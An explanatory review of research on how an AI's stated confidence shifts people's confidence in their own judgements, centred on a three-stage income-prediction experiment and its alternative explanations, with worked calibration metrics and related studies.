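# How an AI's stated confidence changes people's confidence in their own judgement

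## What does it mean for a person's confidence to converge on an AI's?

Confidence convergence occurs when a person's confidence in their own answers moves toward the confidence an AI states in its answers. Suppose someone reads a short profile of a stranger and judges whether the stranger earns more than $50,000 a year. The person answers yes and puts the chance of being right at 65%. An AI also answers yes, with 80% confidence. After a few dozen such questions, the person rates their own answers at about 75% on average, even on questions where no AI takes part, but they are right no more often than they were at the start.

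A person's self-confidence is the probability they state that their own answer to a question is correct. AI confidence is the certainty an AI states for an answer, as a number, a label such as "high" or a phrase such as "almost certainly". Researchers usually call convergence "confidence alignment" or "confidence matching", terms that come from experiments on pairs of people. In *Benefits of spontaneous confidence alignment between dyad members*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2022) use "confidence alignment" to mean that two partners' average confidence levels move toward each other. When an AI's confidence ratings are fixed, convergence can only come from changes in the person's confidence.

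### Final answers, first answers and answers without the AI

What a rise from 65% to 75% means depends on which answer the person is rating.

It may be the final answer, which the person gives after seeing the AI's. Good reasoning then requires a change in confidence, because the AI's answer is evidence. If yes and no were equally likely to begin with, both ratings are accurate, and the person and the AI make their mistakes independently, their confidence can be combined by multiplying the odds. The person's 65% confidence in yes gives odds of 65 to 35, and the AI's 80% gives odds of 4 to 1, so the combined odds are about 7.4 to 1, or 88%. The person should therefore end up more confident than either was alone. If the AI had said no with 80% confidence, the person should have switched to no, with about 68% confidence. In practice the two read the same profile and probably share some mistakes,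 so the justified change is smaller, but it is rarely zero.

Experiments find that people's confidence in their decisions varies with the AI's. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' confidence averaged about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high, and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low. This pattern could appear even if people treat the AI as a source of information and don't change their view of their own ability.

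The rating may instead apply to a first answer, which the person gives before seeing the AI's output on that question. At question 30, for example, the person doesn't yet know the AI's answer or its confidence, only that its stated confidence was usually about 80% on the previous 29 questions. Those earlier ratings are not evidence about question 30, so if the person's confidence in their first answers drifts toward 80%, the drift needs another explanation.

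Or the person may be rating answers to later questions, once the AI is no longer available. Convergence in this case would mean that working with the AI had a lasting effect on how people rate themselves.

Carry-over is convergence in people's confidence in their first answers, given before they see the AI's advice, or in later answers given without the AI. It does not include changes in their confidence in final answers, given after they see the advice. Carry-over is puzzling because the person has received no advice on the question at hand, but it need not be irrational. If an accurate AI keeps agreeing with someone's first answers, that person has some reason to think better of their own judgement. That reason comes from how often the two agree, and the AI's stated confidence adds little to it.

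Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, collected all of these ratings in one experiment and reported carry-over both in first answers and in later answers without the AI. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, looked for a similar effect in a writing task. Participants planned four events, and a random half received a chatbot's advice on the second and third. Everyone planned the fourth event alone, and the earlier advice had no detectable effect on people's confidence going into it. However, the chatbot didn't state how certain it was, so the experiment tested for a lasting effect of advice in general and gave people no confidence level to converge on.

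Convergence can also happen within a single question or in average confidence across many questions. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, a study of 105 pairs of people. They collected confidence ratings before and after the partners interacted on each question, to see whether the partners' confidence grew more similar within that decision. Earlier studies had compared the partners' average confidence over many questions. Carry-over has to be convergence of the average, since the person has no AI rating for the current question to match.

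All of these measures rely on what people report. Private confidence is how sure a person feels, as shown by what they do, and public confidence is how sure they say they are. Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, in *Normative and informational confidence matching*, distinguish people who revise their private confidence from people who only change how they express it. The person in the opening example might write 75% because numbers near 80% have come to seem normal in this task, while feeling as unsure as before. Their rating would look the same if they had actually become more confident.

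### Calibration, and telling right answers from wrong ones

Whether convergence does harm depends partly on what it does to the accuracy of self-confidence, which has two separate components.

Calibration is how closely someone's average confidence matches how often they are right. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) uses the example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it should rain on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. The simplest way to check a person's calibration is to subtract the share of answers they got right from their average confidence. A positive result means they are overconfident.

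Expected calibration error, or ECE, makes the comparison at each level of confidence separately. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

*M* is the number of bins, *N* is the number of answers, and *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number of answers in bin *m*. The terms acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. The following table shows the calculation for an invented set of 40 answers and leaves out empty bins.

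| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap (points) | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 10 | 55% | 60% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 70–80% | 20 | 75% | 65% | 10 | 5 |
| 90–100% | 10 | 95% | 70% | 25 | 6.25 |
| All | 40 | 75% | 65% | | ECE = 12.5 |

This person is overconfident by 10 points on average, but the ECE is 12.5 because they are slightly underconfident in the lowest bin. As *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out, ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so underconfidence in one bin adds to the total just as overconfidence does.

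ECE also depends on the choice of bins and is noisy when there are few answers. Li and colleagues used four bins for 40 answers per stage, or about ten answers per bin. If someone's true accuracy is 65%, luck alone will typically move the observed accuracy in a bin of ten by about 15 points, so even a perfectly calibrated participant would usually get an ECE well above zero.

The other component is metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates a person's right answers from their wrong ones, whatever its average level. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, recommend measures that do not change merely because someone tends to give high ratings. One is the area under the type 2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties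 counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. Another measure, meta-d′, expresses this separation as the level of skill at the task that would produce it if the person's confidence made full use of the evidence behind their answers.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 of these measures on existing data and found that many depend strongly on how well people do the task. If sensitivity differs between two stages of an experiment, the reason may be that the questions in one stage were easier.

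A person's calibration can change while their sensitivity stays the same. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time, and reports 80% confidence whenever they are right and 60% whenever they are wrong. Their average confidence is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 60 = 72%, so they are overconfident by 12 points. If every rating rises by 10 points, their average confidence rises to 82% and their overconfidence to 22 points, but the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as before.

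A person's confidence can converge on an AI's without every rating rising by the same amount. If the AI's usual level is 80%, each of the person's ratings might move halfway toward 80%, or the person might end up saying 80% every time.

| | Original ratings | Plus 10 points | Halfway to 80% | Always 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence when right | 80% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Confidence when wrong | 60% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
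| Average confidence | 72% | 82% | 76% | 80% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 12 | 22 | 16 | 20 |
| Gap between right and wrong (points) | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Area under type 2 ROC curve | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ECE (points) | 36 | 34 | 40 | 20 |

If a person moves each rating halfway to 80%, the ratings stay in the same order but end up closer together. Ratings fluctuate in real data, so those for right and wrong answers would start to overlap. If the person says 80% every time, the ratings no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all.

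In the bottom row, ECE starts at 36 because the answers rated 80% are all right, so those ratings are 20 points too low, and the answers rated 60% are all wrong, so those ratings are 60 points too high. Surprisingly, ECE then falls to its lowest value, 20, in the column where confidence no longer carries any information about which answers are right. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* describes the extreme case for machine classifiers.

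The example in the 2025 review is a classifier that assigns 60% to every item when 60% of the items belong to one class. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. A person who is right 60% of the time and always says 60% also has an ECE of zero, but their confidence doesn't help anyone tell which of their answers are wrong. A study that reports only calibration can therefore miss the problem that matters most to someone choosing between their own answer and the AI's.

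### Overruling the AI

A person overrides an AI when they keep or choose an answer that differs from the AI's. An override is beneficial when the AI is wrong and the person is right. Ending with a wrong answer is called over-reliance if the person followed wrong AI advice, and under-reliance if they rejected correct advice.

Researchers count these errors in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that some researchers count every wrong final answer that agrees with a wrong AI as over-reliance, even if the person had made the same mistake unaided. Li and colleagues count only cases where the person's first answer was right.

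The narrower count requires a human-first order, in which the person commits to an answer before seeing the AI's. In an AI-first order, the person sees the AI's answer first, so there is no uninfluenced answer to compare with. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), participants saw photographs of faces labelled real or synthetic, supposedly by an AI. They went along with the wrong label on 17.9 of 40 faces on average. But people in an earlier study, who saw no labels, were right about 67% of the time. At that rate, participants would have misjudged about 13 of the 40 faces anyway, so the wrong labels may account for only about five of the errors.

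The EU's AI Act also makes the power to override a legal safeguard. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk systems so that human overseers can "disregard, override or reverse" the output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's recommendations.

To use that power well, a person needs a self-assessment that does not come from the AI. When the two disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right, and the person has to judge which is more likely by comparing the AI's confidence with their own. If their self-confidence only copies the AI's usual level, the comparison includes no information about how well they understand the question themselves.

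People seem to act on their self-confidence. An exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence before seeing the AI's answer was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), more confident participants were less likely to hand a task to the AI, even when the analysis controlled for how accurate they believed it to be. Both results are correlations, and people may be more confident on the questions they know more about. But if confidence does affect the choice, even the uniform 10-point rise in the example could do harm. A person who goes with whichever answer has the higher rating would give up a wrong answer held at 60% when the AI says 65%, but would keep it if their confidence had risen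 to 70%.

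## What did the main experiment find, and what else could explain it?

Most of the evidence that people carry an AI's confidence over into their own later answers comes from one experiment. Li and colleagues recruited 270 US adults online and asked them to judge whether people described in short profiles earned more than $50,000 a year. The profiles came from a public census dataset and listed eight facts, including age, years of education, occupation and weekly working hours.

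Participants answered with a slider, moving it left of centre for "less than $50,000" and right for "more". The further they moved it from the centre, the more confident they said they were, from 51% to 100%.

### Three stages of 40 questions

Participants answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. Stage 1 measured each person's usual self-confidence, stage 2 showed whether it changed while they worked with the AI, and stage 3 showed whether any change lasted. Pescetelli and Yeung had used the same sequence with pairs of people.

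The AI was a random forest, a statistical model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Li and colleagues picked the 40 stage 2 questions by hand so that the AI got 32 (80%) right and had an average confidence of 80.4%, which made it well calibrated on average. Its confidence had a standard deviation of 9.6 points across questions.

In stage 2, participants always gave their own answer and confidence before the AI's output appeared, so any influence on these first answers would be carry-over from earlier questions. What happened after the output appeared depended on the AI's role:

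- **Adviser:** the participant saw the AI's answer and confidence, then gave a final answer with a second confidence rating.
- **Peer:** the computer adopted whichever answer had the higher confidence, the participant's or the AI's, and chose at random if they tied.
- **Decision-maker under supervision:** the AI's answer stood, and the participant only watched.

The researchers assigned participants to these roles at random. A random half also got feedback after every question, in all three stages, on whether their answer was right. This made six groups of 45 people.

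Participants earned $6, plus $2 for every stage in which they got more than 90% of the answers right. They earned nothing for rating their confidence accurately, so an inflated rating usually didn't affect their pay. In the peer role it could reduce their chance of a bonus, because it might make their wrong answer prevail over the AI's right one.

### A shift of about two points

Li and colleagues calculated each person's average self-confidence at each stage and how far it was from 80.4% in either direction. Averages of 70% and 90.8%, for example, would both be 10.4 points away. The researchers counted a smaller distance as convergence.

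The distance fell by 0.42 standard deviations between stage 1 and stage 2. In stage 3, when the AI was gone, it was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than in stage 1. Changes this large would very rarely occur by chance (p < .001 for both).

Among people who had the AI as an adviser, the distance between their self-confidence and the AI's confidence averaged 7.9 percentage points in stage 2, with a standard deviation of 5.2. If the spread was similar in the other groups and stages, the distance fell by roughly two points in stage 2, and about one and a half points of that reduction remained in stage 3. Most participants were below the AI's level, so the average distance implies that the advised groups' self-confidence was about 73%. They had moved perhaps a fifth of the way toward the AI's level.

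Without the AI's help, participants answered 63.9% of all 120 questions correctly, and their accuracy did not detectably change between stages (p = .87).

The AI's role made no detectable difference either. In the peer role, people had a motive to state high confidence, because a high rating could make their answer win. In the supervised role, their ratings had no effect on the decision. If the motive to win had caused most of the shift, the shift should have been much larger in the peer role. However, with 90 people in each role, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

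### Did the shift last?

Convergence was weaker among people who received feedback. The table gives the change in distance from the AI's average, in standard deviations. A negative number means self-confidence was closer to the AI's than in stage 1.

| Participants | Stage 2, with the AI | Stage 3, alone again | p-value for stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 270 | −0.42 | −0.30 | < .001 |
| 135 without feedback | −0.53 | −0.41 | < .001 |
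| 135 with feedback | −0.32 | −0.18 | .092 |

Among people who learned whether their answers were right, the difference between stage 1 and stage 3 was not statistically significant. The evidence for persistence therefore comes only from the people who never learned this.

The feedback group's result (p = .092) does not show that feedback removed the carry-over. That p-value is corrected for multiple comparisons, and without the correction it would be about .01. The estimated effect is also in the same direction as in the group without feedback, and a little less than half the size. A separate test found that the pattern across the three stages differed between the two groups (p = .024), so feedback probably weakened convergence, but it remains uncertain whether any of it lasted in the feedback group.

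Li and colleagues attribute the difference to what people learn about their own accuracy from feedback. Someone who is right 64% of the time and keeps hearing about their mistakes has a reason to hold their confidence down, even if the AI's ratings pull it toward 80%.

Feedback had the opposite effect in an experiment by Dan Bang and colleagues on pairs of people, making partners' confidence more similar, according to a summary by Blanchard and colleagues. The two results may be compatible, because feedback should bring the confidence of two similarly able partners closer together but move the confidence of a person who is right 64% of the time away from an AI's 80%.

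"Persistence" was also measured over only a short time. The session was meant to take about 30 minutes, and stage 3 came straight after stage 2. The experiment provides no evidence about whether the effect would last until the next day or carry over to a different task.

### Confidence in final answers

In stage 2, people who had the AI as an adviser rated their confidence in both their first and final answers to each question. Their average confidence was 7.94 points from the AI's average for first answers and 2.98 points from it for final answers.

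This comparison is more secure than the one between stages because the same people rated the same questions minutes or seconds apart, so differences between sets of questions cannot explain the change. Being asked twice might change a rating even if the person learns nothing in between, and the experiment had no group that could be used to measure this. Blanchard and colleagues included such a group in their study of pairs; its members answered every question twice without interacting. Still, being asked twice seems unlikely to account for most of a five-point change toward a number that had just appeared on the screen.

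Good reasoning would also change people's final confidence, but it is odd that theirs ended up so close to the AI's. If someone is 73% confident, an AI agrees with 80% confidence, and the two make independent mistakes, multiplying the odds gives about 92%. But when participants' final answers agreed with the AI's, their average confidence was only about 3.3 points from the AI's 80.4%.

Participants may have sensed that they and the AI made some of the same mistakes, which would justify a smaller increase, or they may have taken the AI's confidence as their own. Li and colleagues suspect that people did the latter to some extent, and point out that the distance was larger, at 6.8 points, when the final answer differed from the AI's. But averages of this kind are consistent with both explanations.

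Participants' final answers usually matched the AI's. On 69% of questions, their first and final answers both matched it. On another 19%, they started with a different answer and switched to the AI's, and on the remaining 12% their final answer differed from the AI's. So when participants disagreed with the AI at first, they switched to its answer at least 60% of the time.

### Everyone worked with the same AI

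The results for first answers are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues assigned roles and feedback at random, but they did not vary the AI's confidence, which averaged 80.4% for everyone. No group did the middle 40 questions alone. The experiment can therefore show that self-confidence changed between stages, but it does not directly test whether the AI's level of confidence caused the change.

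Moving closer to the AI's confidence nearly always meant becoming more confident. Average self-confidence was below the AI's for 245 of the 270 participants in stage 2 and for 241 in stage 3. Anything that made people somewhat more confident would therefore have shrunk the average distance between their confidence and the AI's. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not separate convergence from other causes of rising confidence.

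**Familiarity** is one such cause. After 40 profiles, the task may feel easier even to people who are not getting better at it. Blanchard and colleagues cite several studies in which people who worked in pairs became more confident without becoming more accurate. Familiarity would also explain why the shift was smaller with feedback, since regularly learning about their mistakes should limit how much people's confidence rises.

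But in stage 3, after the AI was gone, the distance between people's confidence and the AI's average grew again by 0.12 standard deviations (p = .002). If familiarity alone explained the earlier change, confidence should have kept rising. Something specific to stage 2 seems to have brought people closer to 80.4%.

The questions themselves could explain that. Each stage used a different set of 40 profiles, and everyone saw the same sets. If the stage 2 profiles looked more clear-cut, people would have been more confident about them with or without an AI. Li and colleagues note that they did not control the difficulty of the questions. Equal accuracy does not rule this explanation out, because a profile can look clear and still mislead people. The large number of participants does not rule it out either, since they all answered the same questions. A difference of two points in average confidence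 between two sets of 40 profiles would not be surprising.

However, people with and without feedback saw the same profiles, so the choice of questions could explain the difference in their results only in combination with another cause, such as familiarity.

The timing of the change could help distinguish these explanations. When participants rated their first answer in stage 2, they had not yet seen any of the AI's ratings. A sudden jump at that point would suggest that the profiles looked easier, or that people felt surer because they expected to work with an AI. If people were converging on the AI's confidence, the change should build up over the following questions. Li and colleagues plot the distance as a moving average over four questions, and it is smaller in stage 2, but they do not test whether it fell suddenly or gradually.

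### The AI often agreed with people

In the most plausible rival explanation, participants may have become more confident because the AI kept giving the same answer as they did, rather than because of how confident it said it was.

In the adviser role, this happened on at least 69% of questions. For people without feedback, it was the only evidence about their own accuracy that they got during the task. Suppose one of them assumes that the AI is right 80% of the time, as its confidence suggests, and that the two of them make mistakes independently. If *p* is the person's own chance of being right, they should agree with the AI when both are right or both are wrong:

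$$0.8\,p + 0.2\,(1-p) = 0.69$$

The solution is *p* ≈ 0.82, so this person could conclude from agreement alone that they are right about 82% of the time, which is almost exactly the AI's average confidence.

The conclusion would be wrong, because people were right about 64% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent of the AI's, they would have agreed with it on only about 58% of questions. They agreed more often than that because they and the AI tended to be right, and wrong, on the same profiles. Participants had no way to see this without feedback.

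The explanation doesn't require people to do the sum. A general impression that "the AI usually thinks what I think" would be enough to raise someone's self-confidence. That impression could last into stage 3 and fade a little there, and it would matter less to people who got direct feedback on their answers. The results match all three predictions. An AI that gave answers without confidence ratings might have had the same effect.

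### People moved in both directions

Li and colleagues argue that the AI cannot just have raised everyone's confidence, because some people who began above the AI's confidence level became less confident, while people who began below it became more confident. They also argue that learning is unlikely to explain the shift, because participants' accuracy did not change.

The movement in both directions rules out a uniform rise, but some of it would occur without any influence from the AI. A person's average confidence in one stage depends partly on chance factors, such as their mood or how familiar the occupations in the profiles were. Unusually high averages in stage 1 will therefore tend to fall later, and unusually low ones will tend to rise. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

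Regression to the mean, combined with a small general rise, can reproduce both reported results. Regression alone does not necessarily shrink the average distance for the whole group, because chance also pushes some people outwards. The table shows four invented people who never see an AI.

| Person | Stage 1 | Later, with chance variation only | Later, with a 3-point rise as well |
|---|---|---|---|
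| A | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| B | 70% | 64% | 67% |
| C | 76% | 84% | 87% |
| D | 84% | 76% | 79% |
| Average | 73.5% | 73.5% | 76.5% |
| Average distance from 80.4% (points) | 8.7 | 8.7 | 7.2 |

With chance variation alone, the four people trade places and the average distance stays the same. When everyone also gains three points, the average distance falls by 1.5 points. Person D, who began above 80.4%, moves down toward it, while Person A, who began well below it, moves up.

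People's confidence ratings might also become more alike as they get used to the slider. If one person moves from 70% to 75% and another from 92% to 86%, both end up about half as far from 80.4% as before. The average distance then shrinks without a general rise in confidence, and this too could happen without an AI.

*Limitations of difference-in-difference for measuring convergence* (Sanker and Cohen Priva, 2019) examines the same kind of measure in speech research, where linguists use it to test whether people come to talk more like each other. The measure can also hide real convergence. Someone who starts at 79% has almost no room to get closer to 80.4%, so ordinary variation in their ratings will mostly count as movement away.

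Answering the objection would require comparing people who started above the AI's confidence level with similar people who had no AI, to see whether those with the AI came down further than chance predicts. The number of people above the AI's average confidence was also small, only 25 in stage 2 and 29 in stage 3.

The argument from accuracy makes it unlikely that people became more confident because they had improved at the task, but it doesn't rule out that they merely felt they had improved.

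Li and colleagues add that a person's accuracy was unrelated to how close their confidence was to the AI's, with correlations of −0.07 in stage 2 and −0.06 in stage 3. But the participants probably differed too little in skill for these correlations to be very informative. Their accuracy over the 120 questions had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and luck alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 4.4 points among people of identical ability.

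### Later accounts overstate the result

Some descriptions of the experiment suggest that it included a comparison group who worked with a less confident AI, but it did not. For example, Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of how AI affects people's assessment of themselves, writes that participants who had worked with a "high-confidence AI" kept their raised self-confidence afterwards. Koch then treats the transfer of confidence from AI to people as a robust mechanism, citing this experiment and one on over-reliance.

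*When AI Confidence Rubs Off on Us* (NUS Computing, 2025), published by the researchers' own university, makes a similar mistake. It reports that an AI's high or low confidence rubs off on people, and that highly confident participants became less sure when the AI "displayed hesitation". The AI was less confident on some questions than on others, but the study compared each person's average confidence with the AI's overall average. It did not report how people reacted to the AI's less confident answers.

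NUS Computing also gets the order of events wrong. In its account, participants made their own prediction after learning the AI's answer and confidence. If that were the order, the shift in stage 2 would be an ordinary response to advice instead of carry-over.

### Varying the AI's confidence

A better test would be to randomly assign people to AIs that give identical answers but state different levels of confidence, such as an average of 65% for one group and 90% for the other. If people's confidence moves toward the AI's, the gap in confidence between the two groups should grow. If people become more confident because of familiarity, easy-looking profiles or frequent agreement, confidence should rise by similar amounts in both groups.

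The analysis could then estimate the AI's influence directly, without using distances:

$$C_{\text{later}} = a + b\,C_{\text{stage 1}} + k\,A + \text{error}$$

*C* is a person's average self-confidence in a given stage, and *A* is the average confidence of the AI they worked with. The coefficient *b* measures how closely people keep to their own usual level, and *a* includes any change that affects everyone. *k* measures convergence. If *k* is 0.2, a 10-point difference in the AI's confidence produces a 2-point difference in the person's. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, *A* was 80.4 for everyone, so *k* cannot be estimated separately from *a*.

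Such an experiment would not need to be large. If people moved about a fifth of the way toward the AI, groups with AIs at 65% and 90% confidence should differ by about five points in stage 2. That is close to one standard deviation of people's average confidence, so 45 people per group would very probably be enough to detect it. The difference in stage 3 should be smaller, three or four points, but there would still be a good chance of detecting it with the same number of people.

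Varying the AI's stated confidence would also help show whether people's confidence converges on the AI's or whether they infer their own accuracy from how often it agrees with them, as they might. If the AI claimed to be right 75% of the time and still agreed with someone on 69% of questions, the earlier equation would put that person's accuracy at 88%, up from 82%. A less confident AI would therefore justify higher self-confidence, whereas convergence predicts lower self-confidence.

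Two more groups would help. One would answer all 120 questions alone, to show how much confidence changes without an AI. The other would see the AI's answers without confidence ratings, to measure the effect of agreement. The researchers should also rotate the three sets of questions between the stages, so that no stage always has the easier-looking profiles.

In Colombatto and colleagues' event-planning experiment, self-confidence fell slightly between the first event and the fourth, whether or not people had received AI advice in between. Without a comparison group that got no advice, the decline could easily have looked like an effect of the AI.

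Researchers have already varied an AI's confidence for other purposes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to identify cities from photographs with the help of an AI that was right 70% of the time. In their first experiment, three groups of 42 people worked with AIs whose average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. People adopted the AI's advice more often when its confidence was higher, at average rates of 40%, 57% and 70%. Only about a quarter of those with an underconfident or overconfident AI recognised that its confidence didn't match its accuracy.

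A difference of ten points was therefore enough to change what people did, and most of them accepted the AI's confidence as accurate. As in the income experiment, participants gave a first answer before they saw the AI's. The researchers measured trust, adoption and accuracy. If they had also asked for a confidence rating with each first answer, they would have run much of the missing test.

In *Learning to Trust* (2026), 200 people worked with AIs that were overconfident, underconfident, normally calibrated or more confident when wrong than when right. They judged whether the AI's answers were correct, so the experiment tested their understanding of the AI's confidence, not their confidence in their own answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) measured self-confidence and found that it varied somewhat with how an AI displayed its uncertainty, but the experiment compared types of display,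 not levels of AI confidence.

Research on pairs of people is more advanced. Some experiments have varied a partner's confidence, and *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* reports a study of confidence matching and a preregistered replication. These had only 12 and 15 participants, however. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the three-stage experiment with an AI.

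The existing data could still give a partial answer. The AI's confidence varied from question to question, and each participant saw the stage 2 questions in a random order, so it was a matter of chance whether the AI's last rating before a new profile was high or low. If the AI's ratings shift people's self-confidence towards its own, participants should be a little more confident in their first answers after a run of high ratings than after a run of low ones.

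The analysis would have to allow for the participant's own recent ratings. This is because profiles on which the AI is confident are probably clear to people too, and giving one confident answer may make people more confident in the next. The analysis would detect only a short-lived influence, and could not show whether people's confidence stays higher once the AI is gone. But unlike the comparison between stages, it would compare moments that differed by chance in how confident the AI had just been.

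## What do other studies of AI advice show about people's confidence?

Few other experiments could have detected carry-over. Most measure people's confidence only after they have seen the AI's advice on a question, so the ratings reflect confidence in final answers. Some also collect a rating before the advice, but use it only as a baseline for the change that follows. Only the event-planning study by Colombatto and colleagues looked for carry-over.

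These experiments can show what else changes people's confidence when they work with an AI, and by how much. Any such influence is a possible alternative explanation for the shift in the income experiment.

### When the AI's certainty varied

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to check eight factual claims with an AI's help, including the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. Participants saw the AI's verdict and a percentage for its certainty, and could open the two documents the verdict was based on. They chose between using the verdict and doing more research, then rated their confidence in that choice from 1 to 7. The experiment is also a chapter of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, and it produced the thesis ratings quoted earlier.

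Participants were more confident when the AI's certainty was above 50%, and this difference was very consistent across participants (F(1, 207) = 27.9, p < .001), but it may have had little to do with the percentage on the screen. The certainty figure reflected how strongly the documents led the language model toward one verdict, and participants could read the same documents. Conflicting documents could have lowered both the model's certainty and the reader's confidence. The test shows that people were reliably more confident about the four claims with high AI certainty than about the four with low certainty, but it doesn't show why.

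People's confidence can easily differ between two sets of four questions. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, one group answered eight medical questions with an AI that displayed no certainty. They were still 0.4 points more confident, on a five-point scale, on the four questions the AI had answered correctly than on the other four.

The ratings that Warren and colleagues collected also measure people's confidence in their choice of what to do, which differs from self-confidence as defined here. Someone who sees that the AI is only 31% certain has a good reason to choose "do more research", and may be very confident in that choice while having no idea whether the claim is true. Participants used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when its certainty was high and 47% when it was low, although here too the claims differed.

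*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* provides a cleaner comparison because its 192 participants answered the same questions and were randomly assigned to four groups of 48. All of them read the same responses from a language model. Three groups also saw how uncertain the model was, shown as a single figure for the whole response, a figure for each step of its reasoning, or shading on individual words. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group that saw no uncertainty.

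| Uncertainty display | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | Agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.58 | 67% |
| Whole response | 4.09* | 3.50 | 66% |
| Each reasoning step | 3.96* | 3.44 | 67% |
| Individual words | 4.16 | 3.62 | 73%* |

Two of the three displays lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Convergence could explain this if the displays made people notice that the AI was less sure than they were. But the displays could also have lowered confidence by reminding people that the answer might be wrong, or by showing a diagram that made the question look complicated.

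The table also shows that researchers can't infer how confident people are in their own judgement from how much they rely on the AI. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often but didn't detectably change their confidence. The other two displays lowered people's confidence and left agreement about the same.

According to the summary in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that the phrase "I'm not sure, but…" made people rely less on a language model when it was wrong. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but…" reduced reliance less. These results are about reliance, so they don't show whether people who read a hedged answer also become less sure of their own judgement.

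In a 2022 experiment with 458 people, AI advice increased overconfidence, but showing the AI's certainty alongside the advice reduced it. So displaying an AI's certainty doesn't always make people more confident. This is compatible with convergence, since a person's confidence should fall if the AI is less confident than they are. The effect should depend on whether the AI's stated confidence is above or below the person's own, and on what people would have assumed about the AI if it had stated none.

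### Advice without a stated confidence level

When an AI never states how confident it is, people have no level of confidence to match, so any change in their own confidence must have another cause.

Colombatto and colleagues report that a chatbot's advice causes people's self-confidence to rise, but their evidence is weaker than that claim suggests. In the second of their two studies, a randomised experiment, 300 people rated their confidence before and after writing each plan. Average self-confidence afterwards, adjusted for the earlier rating, was the same with and without advice (p = .999). The second rating followed the first less closely with advice (slope 0.68) than without it (slope 0.79), but this difference only just reached statistical significance (p = .042).

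Based on the slopes, advice would make no difference to someone whose confidence was average beforehand. Someone who began one standard deviation below average would finish about 0.11 standard deviations higher with advice than without it, and someone who began one above would finish about 0.11 lower. The advice seems to have moved people's confidence slightly toward the average without raising it overall.

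This pattern resembles convergence, but the AI stated no confidence level that could have caused it. Perhaps people who all work from the same draft come to feel similarly about the result. Whatever the reason, the pattern also weakens the argument that movement from both directions in the income experiment shows the influence of the AI's 80.4%.

People's confidence in the AI changed more clearly. Participants who received advice rated the chatbot about a quarter of a standard deviation higher afterwards than those who did not (p < .001).

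In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice, and they asked for it on 81% of events. Those who declined it finished more confident in themselves than those who took it, even after adjusting for their earlier ratings. The difference in average confidence disappeared when people were randomly assigned to see the advice or not, so it probably arose because people who decline help differ from people who accept it, not because taking advice holds self-confidence back.

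In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) found that people's confidence rose whether or not the advice helped. They asked 98 people to judge 40 claims as true or false and to say whether they were unsure, somewhat sure or very sure. Participants could then request advice, which came in eight styles. Some advice supplied the key fact, some gave step-by-step reasoning, and some was deliberately misleading or absurd. The researchers compiled or wrote all of it.

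Average accuracy rose from 56% to 72%, but the improvement was statistically significant for only five of the eight styles of advice. Confidence rose with all eight. In one style, Socratic questioning, the advice was only a question. For the claim that Phil Knight created the company ASICS, it was "How are Nike and ASICS connected?" These questions contain no answer and no level of certainty. They did not detectably improve accuracy, but people still became more confident.

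Part of the rise in confidence probably comes from the experiment's design. Participants asked for advice on 77% of claims, and presumably more often when unsure. Anyone who started at "unsure", the lowest of three options, could only stay there or become more confident. No group reconsidered the claims without advice, so the experiment can't show how much confidence would have risen just from thinking about the claims for longer.

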